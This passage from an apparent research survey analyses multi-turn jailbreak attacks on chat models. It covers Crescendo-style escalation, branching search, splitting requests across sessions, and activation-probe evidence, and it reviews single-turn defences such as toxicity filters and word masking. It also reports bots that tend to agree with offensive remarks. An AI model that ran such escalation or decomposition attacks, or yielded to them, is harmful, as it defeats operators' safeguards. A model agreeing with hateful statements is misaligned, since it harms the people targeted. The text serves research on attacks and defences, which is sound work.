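As in the study by Perez and colleagues, the same judge, here GPT-4o, both guided the attack and decided whether it had worked. Rahman and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with those of the HarmBench classifier 84.5% of the time and with those of LlamaGuard 3 69.1% of the time.

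All these target models have since had successors. Li and colleagues reran a version of X-Teaming in 2026 with seven turns, and it succeeded on 82% of requests with GPT-4o but only 47% with the newer Gemini-3.1-Flash. With a single fixed plan, the rates were 54% and 27%, so X-Teaming's planning helped against both models. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the planning raised the success rates.

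### Searching and splitting

A branching attack treats the conversation as a tree. It sends several alternative messages from the same point, has a judge score the replies, and continues only from the best. If it writes three messages at each point and keeps the best two conversations after each turn, five turns take $3+4\times6=27$ messages. Following every branch would take $3+9+27+81+243=363$.

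Zhou and Arel built such a search in *Tempest* (2025). As Li and colleagues describe it, the system explores many branches in parallel and shares signs of partial compliance among them, so an opening in one conversation can shape the messages in another. This sharing puts it in the branching class. X-Teaming also tries many plans, but Li and colleagues classify it as a single-conversation method. They report no success rates for branching attacks because they found no implementation whose components they could switch on and off separately.

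Branching requires returning to an earlier point in the conversation. Some chat interfaces let users edit an earlier message, which is how Russinovich and colleagues backtracked by hand. Without that feature, an attacker can send the same opening messages in a new conversation, but random sampling will usually produce different replies.

*Task decomposition* means breaking the goal into parts that look harmless separately. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos that divides a programming task into functions, requests each one separately and joins the answers into working code. An attacker can request the parts in one conversation or spread them over several. The survey reports no success rate for this class either.

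Splitting a request across sessions doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of steering, because no single reply contains the target. It works for code or instructions, which are just as useful when the attacker assembles them. It wouldn't help someone who wants the shop's bot to recommend a rival's kettle, since a ranking from one conversation and a comparison from another don't make a recommendation by the bot. It also isn't escalation, because the sessions share no history and so one can't change the odds of success in the next. It is still harder to defend against, because each conversation may look harmless on its own.

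### Three explanations

The conversation history is part of the model's input, so earlier turns can change later replies. Researchers disagree about what in the history makes a model do something it would otherwise refuse.

Russinovich and colleagues explain Crescendo by comparing it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They suggest that models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The shop's bot has already written that noise matters most and that the rival's kettle is quietest, so refusing to conclude that the rival's kettle is better would fit poorly with its earlier statements.

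Another candidate is *instruction drift*, where the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. The instruction to recommend only the shop's own kettles is at the top of the input, and by the fourth turn several hundred words may separate it from the reply. Li and colleagues list drift among the weaknesses that attackers exploit, but they don't measure it.

The intent may also be hard to detect because, in a well-constructed escalation, no single message clearly asks for something the model has learned to refuse.

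The test with skipped turns helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. If drift alone explained the effect, any conversation of the same length should work. If consistency alone did, the model should have accepted the explicit request as readily as the indirect one, but the explicit request almost always failed after the same two turns. That fits the idea of thinly spread intent, because the explicit request revealed more of the intent in the final message. However, the indirect request succeeded only 17.3% of the time without the first turn and 99.9% with it, although its wording was equally vague both times. A vague final message therefore isn't enough, and something in the earlier turns must also contribute.

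### What the activations show

A more direct approach is to look at a model's activations while it processes an attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) does this for five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against single-message attacks.

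They first trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It distinguished harmful from harmless replies to single messages with over 99% accuracy on unseen examples. They then took the final, harmful reply from each Crescendo conversation and, without changing its words, varied how much of the earlier conversation preceded it. With $k=1$ the model processed the reply after only the last user message, with $k=2$ after the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. For each $k$ they recorded the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful.

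The share tended to fall as $k$ rose, usually with a sharp drop between the first step and the second. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content raised the share substantially. The reply was identical throughout, so the model represented the same text as more or less harmful depending on how the conversation had reached it.

Two further tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues bear on the consistency explanation. In the first, they pasted the whole history into one user message, which removed the markers showing which parts the model had written. The probe's results barely changed, which is evidence against any version of the explanation that depends on the model treating its earlier words as its own. In the second, they hid the earlier replies from the model but kept the user's messages. This made the reply look more harmful in some conversations and made little difference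 in others. The content of earlier replies can therefore matter, but apparently as context, like anything else in the input.

The main result is less conclusive than it looks. The probe was trained on single exchanges, and a reply at the end of a long conversation differs from those in many ways besides harmfulness, as the paper acknowledges. The paper does not test the same harmful reply after several turns of unrelated small talk and a direct request. If the probe also classified that reply as harmless, length alone could explain the pattern. The sharp drop at the second step may also occur because the input at $k=1$ is odd, since a message that says "write more about that one" makes little sense when nothing comes before it.

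In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied more cases and got a result that at first seems to conflict with the earlier one. They ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack against three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and examined the activations at the end of the user's message instead of those for the reply.

They looked for a *harmfulness direction*, the average activation for harmful goals minus the average for harmless goals on matching topics. They computed one direction from goals stated in a single message and another from the last turn of whole conversations. One can measure how well a direction separates the two kinds by how often a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

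Separation improved as the attacks went on, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and was best for the direction computed from conversations. Removing the history or compressing it into a single message generally made separation worse. By the late turns, the models' activations contained a fairly clear sign that the conversation was harmful, which could be detected at least by a method that had learned from conversations and had the full history.

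Part of this may simply be because attackers ask for what they want more openly toward the end, as Husieva and Alvarez note, and open requests are easier to recognise. The directions for different attacks also pointed different ways and worked less well on one another's conversations, X-Teaming's least of all, so each may have captured its attack's style as well as harmfulness.

Husieva and Alvarez build on a 2025 finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. As a stand-in for refusal, they estimated a second direction by subtracting the average activation in failed attacks from the average in successful ones. This direction was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. If two directions are at right angles, activations can move a long way along one without moving along the other. A conversation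 could then raise a model's harmfulness score from 1 to 3 without changing its tendency to refuse, which may explain why the models complied.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a probe trained on single exchanges to the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest signal from a direction learned from conversations and applied to the user's message. An escalating conversation could well look harmless by the standards of single messages and still differ recognisably from a harmless conversation. If so, "too thin to see" describes a safeguard trained on single messages better than it describes the model.

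Neither study shows that these patterns cause an attack to succeed. A direction can separate harmful from harmless conversations without influencing the reply. Husieva and Alvarez call their results correlational and suggest changing the activations directly as the next step. If strengthening the refusal direction late in a conversation stopped the attack, while strengthening the harmfulness direction did nothing, the evidence for their account would be considerably stronger. Instruction drift needs a separate test, since neither study measured how much influence the system prompt still had by the last turn.

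## Does the conversation matter, or only the number of attempts?

Someone who escalates over ten turns also gets ten chances to succeed. Multi-turn attacks might succeed more often than single messages only because they involve more tries. If so, conversation isn't a weakness in its own right, and a model that refuses single messages reliably enough should also resist attacks in long conversations.

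The case for treating conversation as a separate weakness has three premises:

1. Multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single messages.
2. They still do when both get the same number of tries.
3. The advantage comes from how each turn builds on the earlier ones, and not just from the extra text in the history.

There is plenty of evidence that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn ones. There is less evidence about why, and some of that depends heavily on who judges the replies.

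### Success in one turn and in several

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and about 470 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The tests didn't include the system prompts and filters that a finished product would add. Conley and Chang both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

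Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. At least ten of the 15 models were clearly worse at resisting attacks over several turns. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted single prompts best, rose from 2.2% to 11.2%. With 470 attacks the margin of error is about three points, so that increase isn't chance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

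Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern, with single prompts succeeding more often than multi-turn attacks. Against Nova Micro, 64.9% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with only 30.9% of the multi-turn attacks. Extra turns can't in themselves put an attacker at a disadvantage, because a multi-turn attacker can always open with the best single prompt available, so the reversal must come from differences between the two sets of attacks. Cisco's team had deliberately included single prompts with high success rates, while the multi-turn attacks followed strategies such as role-play. The choice of attacks may also explain part of the gap for the other models.

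Crescendo-style attacks, which escalate gradually, succeeded 20.0% of the time across all the models, the lowest rate of five strategy families. Role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. This is mild evidence against the idea that gradual escalation is what makes conversations dangerous, although role-play over several turns may well involve some escalation.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) compared conversations with single messages on the same harmful requests. Its dataset contains 10,389 conversations of two to six turns. Their scripts are fixed, so the attacker can't reword a message after a refusal. The single messages came from an automated attack generator. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

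Each attack got one try, which makes this comparison fairer than Cisco's in one respect. However, Song and colleagues had built the collection by testing conversations on several models and keeping those that succeeded often enough, while the single messages apparently went through no such selection. The comparison also used only requests for which a working conversation already existed. This selection would produce a gap in success rates between conversations and single messages even if the extra turns contributed nothing.

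### What more tries can explain

If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A 5% chance repeated 20 times gives 64%. One can also turn the formula around and ask how many independent tries it would take to match a multi-turn success rate $s$:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

In the kettle example, where preparation raised the chance of success from 2% to 40%, matching the result by asking outright would take about 25 separate conversations. The four escalating messages are therefore worth far more than four tries. The gaps that Conley and Chang found are much easier to match:

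| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Independent tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |

If each turn were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, an attacker could produce all of these results in about ten turns or fewer. The gaps alone are therefore weak evidence that earlier turns in the conversations helped later ones succeed.

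The formula favors this objection because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose half the requests never work and the other half work on 10% of tries. The average success rate is still 5%, but only 44% of requests would get at least one success in 20 tries.

Real retries show the same pattern. Song and colleagues ran each script up to ten times. On a small open model from DeepSeek, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6% of the scripts worked on one try, 66.5% within five and 77.9% within ten. If every try had independently had the same 26.6% chance of working, 79% of the scripts would have worked within five tries and 95% within ten.

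Retries can still matter more than the quality of the attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, the MultiBreak scripts succeeded 80.4% of the time on one try, compared with 58.2% for RedQueen, an older collection built from templates. Within ten tries, the rates were 93.2% and 93.0%.

Some studies don't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of retries. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports that multi-turn attacks raised success by up to 51% compared with single messages. Its attacker rewrites the request after each failure, so every extra turn is also an extra try. An attack with a one-in-three chance per message would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, even if the conversation had no effect.

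A fairer test lets single-message attacks query the model as often as multi-turn attacks do. He and colleagues did roughly that when they compared their five-turn attacks with PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting one message. PAIR could also query the target model five times and learn from its replies, but the target saw earlier attempts only in the five-turn attacks. However, He and colleagues had trained their own attacker for the task and ran PAIR with an ordinary model, so a difference in success can't be attributed to the conversation alone.

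### Folding a conversation into one message

Another test is to combine the user's messages from a conversation into a single message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with 537 conversations in which professional red-teamers had got a model to produce harmful content. They presented the messages as a list of questions to answer in order, and tried three formats for the list. They call the method M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn".

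| Model | Original conversation | Each single-message format | Any of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

According to the abstract, single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure uses the most harmful of three single-message replies, which gives the single messages three tries to the conversation's one. Individually, the single-message formats did better than the conversation in six of 12 comparisons and worse in the other six. On average, they were about two points ahead.

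On a stricter measure, which counts only replies with the highest possible harm score, the single messages scored lower than the conversations in ten of the 12 comparisons, by as much as 16 points on GPT-4o-mini. Putting the conversation into one message apparently made little difference to whether the models complied, but they complied less fully.

Escalation may still matter. The single message contains the same steps in the same order, and the model answers them in that order, so its early answers are already in the text when it reaches the last question. M2S removes the boundaries between turns but keeps much of the build-up. Similarly, when Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation history into one user message, their probe's results barely changed.

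A conversation can help an attacker by changing the text that the model responds to and by showing the attacker what works. M2S takes conversations that red-teamers have already held and turns them into single messages. The red-teamers had already learned what works by then, so M2S can't measure how often someone would succeed by writing a single message from scratch. Ha and colleagues also found that some tactics, such as asking a model to carry on after it has refused, seem to depend on a real exchange.

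### Asking again or escalating

Li and colleagues compared persistence with escalation directly, using 100 harmful requests and four models. In the first condition, they made each request once. In the second, they asked up to ten times, and a second model slightly rephrased the request after each refusal. In the third, they spent up to ten turns on foot-in-the-door, an attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones.

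| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence raised the success rate by two to six percentage points over a direct request, which could be chance with 100 requests. Escalation raised it by 39 to 62 points. A direct request to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 72% of the time, almost exactly what escalation achieved, but ten rounds of asking reached only 18%. This is the best evidence that repetition and escalation work differently.

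But the experiment doesn't quite test the strongest form of the objection, because the repeated attempts were all made in one conversation, where earlier refusals may have made later ones more likely. Starting a new conversation for each attempt might have worked better, but probably not by much with plain requests, since GPT-4o complied with only 7% of Luo and Han's when each was tried 15 times. A varied set of single-message attacks might do better.

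The conversation history also differed, containing harmless discussion of the topic under escalation but refused requests under persistence. Escalation may have worked better because the requests grew gradually, or because any friendly discussion of the topic would have helped.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and changed only which questions they asked before the final request, and in what order. They chose the questions from a set that another team had graded by maliciousness. They made 50 final requests of each of seven open models.

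| Model | Rising malice | Mild questions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The content of the conversation clearly matters, because the number of turns can't explain a difference between 24% and 96%. The evidence for escalation is weaker. A series of mild questions worked as well as increasingly malicious ones on both Vicuna models, and a random order worked as well on Mistral. Increasing malice clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3.

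Li and colleagues also varied the pace of escalation, keeping the final level and the number of steps fixed. One schedule succeeded on 96% of requests with Llama-3 and 28% with Qwen2, while steady escalation succeeded on 68% with Llama-3 and 100% with Qwen2. Pace therefore seems to matter, and in different ways for different models. But steady escalation succeeded on 96% of requests with ChatGLM in this experiment and 74% in the previous one, so either the set-ups differed or the results vary a good deal from run to run.

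A test of ActorAttack comes closest to measuring the effects of both the conversation and the number of attempts within one attack. ActorAttack approaches its target by several routes, each built around a different person or thing connected with the topic, so adding a route adds an attempt. It also plans a chain of reasoning for each route. When Li and colleagues increased the number of routes from one to five, success rose, but by less and less. Removing the planned reasoning reduced success substantially, and they judge that the reasoning contributes more than the extra routes.

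### Replaying the end of a conversation

An attack that succeeded after five turns may not have needed all five. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* by dropping messages from the start of an attack. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, and the model wrote new replies.

Let $v_j$ be the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original attack, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages up to that turn. The *effective horizon* is

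$$H=\min\{k:\ \tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that still counts as a match. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack do as well on their own as all five, the effective horizon is 2, or 40% of the original length.

The study covers X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B and attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Successful attacks of three or more turns had an average effective horizon of roughly 50% to 60% of their length. A larger run with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, whose effective horizon averaged 51% of their length, or about 2.6 messages. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

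The pattern also held for failed X-Teaming attacks, measured at the turn where they came closest to success. Among those that reached a score of 4 out of 5, the effective horizon was 73% of the messages for attacks that took two turns to get there and 53% for those that took five.

These averages suggest that a good part of a typical attack is search, which the attacker could leave out afterwards. The five-turn attacks still took more than two messages on average, so the averages don't suggest that one message is usually enough.

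They may also make the early turns look less useful than they are. Wei and colleagues seem to have replayed each shortened attack only once, and they used the shortest one that worked as the horizon. Suppose all five messages together work 90% of the time and any shorter version works 30% of the time, so dropping messages is a bad idea. At least one of the four shorter versions would still succeed 76% of the time by luck, and the average effective horizon would be 54%, close to what the study found. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

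A short horizon also doesn't mean the attacker could have skipped the early turns. X-Teaming writes its fourth message after reading three replies, and might never have written it without them. Wei and colleagues make this point themselves. But once someone has found the messages in a long attack, they may be able to share just two or three of them in place of the whole conversation.

### How budgets and judges change the ranking

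Multi-turn attacks also differ from one another in how many tries they get and who judges them. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues ran five of them on the same 159 harmful requests. They first gave each attack the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 messages in total, and its own judge. They then cut the budget to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-4o were:

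| Attack | Original settings and judge | Smaller budget | Three judges | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

(ActorBreaker is a later version of ActorAttack.)

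Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. The changes were even larger on GPT-5, where Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 11.3% and foot-in-the-door from 71.1% to 7.6%. X-Teaming came first there with 25.2%, ahead of Crescendo with 18.3%.

The smaller budget shows how much each attack depends on extra tries. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new route when one fails, lost more than half its success on GPT-4o. X-Teaming, which can restart with a new plan, lost 16 points on GPT-4o and 25 on GPT-5. Crescendo improved slightly on GPT-4o, but the difference is only eight requests out of 159 and is probably chance.

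The choice of judge had the largest effect on foot-in-the-door, the escalation attack that Li and colleagues compared with persistence, reducing its success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so this drop doesn't carry over directly to their results. A proportional drop would reduce their 71% for escalation on GPT-4o to about 14%, below the 18% for persistence. A lenient judge is likely to favour escalation because it produces long, on-topic replies that may look harmful, while persistence mostly produces refusals.

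Requiring all three judges to agree may be too strict. An attack also stops once its own judge counts a reply as a success, even if a later reply might have convinced the other two. Even under that standard, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o, using at most ten messages. That rate is far higher than persistence achieved in ten attempts, although the requests differed. All five attacks in MT-JailBench are multi-turn, so it doesn't show how well a good single-message attack would have done with ten tries.

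Automated judges disagree just as much about scripted conversations. Song and colleagues measured a success rate on the DeepSeek model of 83.3% with the safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini. When people checked a sample, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge only 13% of the time. Llama Guard was still unreliable, because it marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful. For replies from GPT-4.1-mini, people agreed more often with the GPT judge (91%) than with Llama Guard (79%). A judge that works well on one model's replies can therefore be badly wrong about another's.

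Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of an attack matter most with the budget and judges held constant. They started from Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Replacing the component that writes the messages made the largest difference. The rules for rewording a message and for deciding when to retry or restart mattered less.

Crescendo and X-Teaming, which did best under the controlled conditions, write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three methods plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference in results. If so, much of the benefit of a conversation comes from what the attacker learns during it, which would also explain why people can often shorten an attack or combine it into one message afterwards.

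Restarting helped even the attacks that use conversation well. Zhang and colleagues ran two of these, Crescendo and X-Teaming, repeatedly. Crescendo's message writer used the same general strategy in every run, so its conversations differed only because of random sampling, while X-Teaming's writer got a new plan each time. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming improved more slowly but ended up at about the same level.

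## Defences built for single toxic messages

Developers built many early chatbot safeguards to prevent another Tay. They wanted to stop bots from insulting people, and a safeguard could often do that by checking one message or reply at a time. Such a *single-turn defence* has more difficulty stopping a user who has chosen an output in advance and is willing to take ten turns to reach it.

### Blocking the reply and changing the subject

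The most direct safeguard is an output filter built on a toxicity classifier. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, added one to BlenderBot. Their classifier checks the user's message as well as the reply. If it flags either, the bot offers to change the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. The suggestion becomes part of the conversation history, and the chat continues.

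Xu and colleagues tested this on 180 conversations in which paid attackers had tried to make a bot say something offensive. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged it.

| System | Acceptable replies | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | None |
| With a toxicity classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier also trained on attacks against bots | 94.4% | 0.3% |
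| With that classifier and one for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

People were about as willing to have a long conversation with these filtered bots as with the original.

The attackers had written most of the 180 conversations against other bots, and they couldn't respond to the new replies. The figures therefore cover only single replies to fixed attacks, and giving one acceptable reply is easier than giving acceptable replies throughout a conversation. If each reply had an independent 5.6% chance of being unacceptable, ten replies would include at least one unacceptable reply 44% of the time.

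Xu and colleagues used human judges because, they warn, the system "will appear to be perfect" if the same classifier both filters and scores its replies.

### Masking the words that provoked the reply

A sudden change of subject derails the conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues, who proposed a defence alongside their trigger attacks on DialoGPT, wanted the bot to give a relevant answer without the toxicity. Suppose a user writes "What do you think of my dreadful singing?" and the bot drafts "You sound awful". Their defence works like this:

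1. A classifier called Toxic-bert flags the draft.
2. A program estimates how much each word in the draft contributed to that verdict, and picks out "awful".
3. Another program estimates which word in the user's message did most to make the bot write "awful", and picks out "dreadful".
4. The system hides "dreadful" and has the bot reply again. If Toxic-bert flags the new draft too, the system repeats the process and hides another word.

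This eliminated 100% of the toxic replies to the trigger attacks, as measured by Toxic-bert. That score is nearly guaranteed, because the process repeats until Toxic-bert stops flagging the draft. The result does show that hiding one to three words was always enough to get a draft past Toxic-bert. Changing the subject also scored 100%.

The researchers also attacked DialoGPT by hand and got toxic replies in 10% of cases. One round of masking reduced those replies by 70%. Human-written attacks are better evidence, but the researchers wrote these themselves. They also seem to have tested the defence on attacks they had already made, in which case nobody tried new wording after the masking.

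Their largest test used 100,000 prompts from a public collection known to make language models produce toxic text. They had GPT-2 continue each prompt and applied one round of masking. Toxic continuations fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective API (a widely used toxicity-scoring service), and 23% according to the classifier from Xu and colleagues.

Part of that gap arises because masking only starts when Toxic-bert flags something, and Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three classifiers. Suppose a stricter classifier flags 1,000 texts and Toxic-bert flags 300 of them. Even if masking fixed all 300, the reduction measured by the stricter classifier would be only 30%. Masking could therefore work well on the texts it changes and still produce the 23% figure. But more than three quarters of what the strictest classifier counted as toxic remained after masking,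 so 81% is a poor summary of how much toxicity the defence removes.

The advantage in conversational quality is better supported. Human raters compared 27 conversations per defence and found the masked replies more fluent and more relevant than replies that changed the subject.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail when no single word makes a sentence toxic. Their defence also looks for the cause of a bad reply in the user's latest message. In the kettle example, the bot recommended the rival's kettle mostly because of earlier turns, so masking a word in the final request for a conclusion would probably not prevent the recommendation.

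### Retraining on human attacks

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tried to make classifiers harder to fool. They trained one on Wikipedia comments and paid people to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They then retrained it on 1,000 such messages and had people attack the new version. Attackers earned one point for each message that got past the classifier, up to five points per session, with two tries per point.

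The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The attackers had to rely less on obvious words. When people wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 1.2% in the third round.

To check that the attacks themselves made the difference, Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on an equal number of ordinary offensive messages. They compared the two by *F1 score*, which combines recall $R$, the share of offensive messages a classifier catches, with precision $P$, the share of its flags that are correct:

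$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On the attack messages, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6% and the other 41.8%.

In a fourth round, attackers saw part of a conversation and wrote the next message. The classifier from the third round still judged that message alone. The average score rose to 2.89, because attackers could now write messages that were offensive only in context.

The setback may have been larger than that. In the first three rounds, 74.3%, 31.1% and 18.3% of individual messages got past the classifiers. With two tries per point, those rates should give scores of about 4.7, 2.6 and 1.7, and the actual scores were close. In the conversation round, 76.8% got past, which should give 4.7, but the actual score was 2.89. One of the figures may be wrong, or the scoring may have differed. Either way, the attackers did better than in the third round. A retrained classifier later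 recovered some of the lost performance, especially when it could also read the conversation.

### Teaching the model to decline

Anyone who runs an open model can remove a separate filter, so Xu and colleagues also tried to build the safeguard into the model. Wherever their classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, and they trained BlenderBot on the result. The share of acceptable replies to the 180 attacks rose from 55.0% to 75.6%, a smaller improvement than with the separate classifier.

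Refusal training in current models follows the same idea. When its examples are single harmful requests, it directly raises

$$p(\text{refusal}\mid s,q),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and $q$ the request. Someone who escalates instead faces

$$p(\text{refusal}\mid s,H,q),$$

with a long conversation history $H$. The training examples say little about that probability, so the model may or may not refuse as reliably late in a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, note that developers frequently do refusal training on short, single-turn conversations.

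### A plain "yes"

These defences assume, to varying degrees, that harm is visible in a single message, that hostile messages look unusual, that attackers don't adapt, and that the unwanted output is toxic in itself.

Suppose a user writes a hateful statement, asks whether the bot agrees, and gets the reply "yes". The reply is harmless when read alone, but a user who wants an embarrassing screenshot may find it as useful as a hateful sentence from the bot.

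In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested Perspective API and Detoxify, the software package that includes Toxic-bert, on about 11,000 message-reply pairs they had collected. Each reply looks harmless alone, but nearly half are unsafe in context.

| What the classifier read | Detoxify, F1 on unsafe replies | Perspective API, F1 on unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
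| Reply only | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Message and reply together | 56.9% | 57.7% |

Random labels would score 48.1%. If at least half of a classifier's flags were correct, an F1 score of about 10% means it caught only about one unsafe reply in twenty.

The classifiers scored low partly because, when building the collection, the researchers removed replies that looked unsafe on their own. The test shows that these classifiers can't recognise replies that are unsafe only in context, but it doesn't measure how often bots produce them.

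The improvement in the second row is also less useful than it looks. Sun and colleagues attribute it to toxic content in the users' messages. A classifier that reacts to a hateful message will tend to flag the exchange whether the bot answers "yes" or "no". Scores on safe replies did fall by 9 to 11 percentage points. A classifier trained to judge replies in context reached 84.7% on unsafe replies.

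Bots tend to agree with offensive remarks. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* calls this the "yea-sayer effect". In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add a comment to each of 2,000 Reddit threads. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an earlier comment if it was offensive. They probably learned this from people, who agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones.

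Most of the models' offensive comments were offensive without any context, so the assumption that harm shows in one message often holds. But a word list can still miss most of these comments. DialoGPT wrote 179 offensive comments, and only about six contained anything from a list of 378 bad words and phrases. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from using listed words, the share of its replies that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another.

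Many target outputs aren't toxic, even in context. A toxicity classifier isn't designed to block a recommendation for a rival's kettle or an offer to sell a car for one dollar. Xu and colleagues wanted their bot to avoid politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual or romantic topics, but their toxicity classifier flagged only 9.6% of test messages about these, so they had to train a separate classifier. Operators can do the same for other unwanted outputs, but they have to anticipate them.

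### Ordinary messages and attackers who learn

An input check works best when hostile messages stand out, as the gibberish triggers did to a perplexity filter, but many effective messages don't stand out. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, offensive messages drew an offensive reply about a third of the time. Harmless messages were about 2.5 times less effective, which implies that they still drew an offensive reply roughly 13% of the time.

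The researchers later changed their instructions to encourage attackers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of using profanity. The attackers' messages then became less offensive, while the bots' replies became more offensive. One attacker got past the filter with the 94.4% score by asking whether the bot would kill another person if nobody could see. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning later settled on questions with the same premise of being unseen.

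Attackers also improved during a conversation. Each further utterance multiplied the odds of an unacceptable reply by about 1.15, or about fourfold over ten utterances. Xu and colleagues believe people were learning the particular bot's weaknesses. The growing conversation history may also have contributed, since Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies were more common after earlier offensive replies. A test with fixed conversations misses at least the effect of attackers learning.

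Of the defences above, only the repeated retraining by Dinan and colleagues accounts for adaptation, and even there attackers can adapt again after each retraining. The third round collected only messages that the second-round classifier had missed. After retraining, the classifier reached an F1 score of 59.9% on messages of that kind, so many would still have got through.

### People against hardened models

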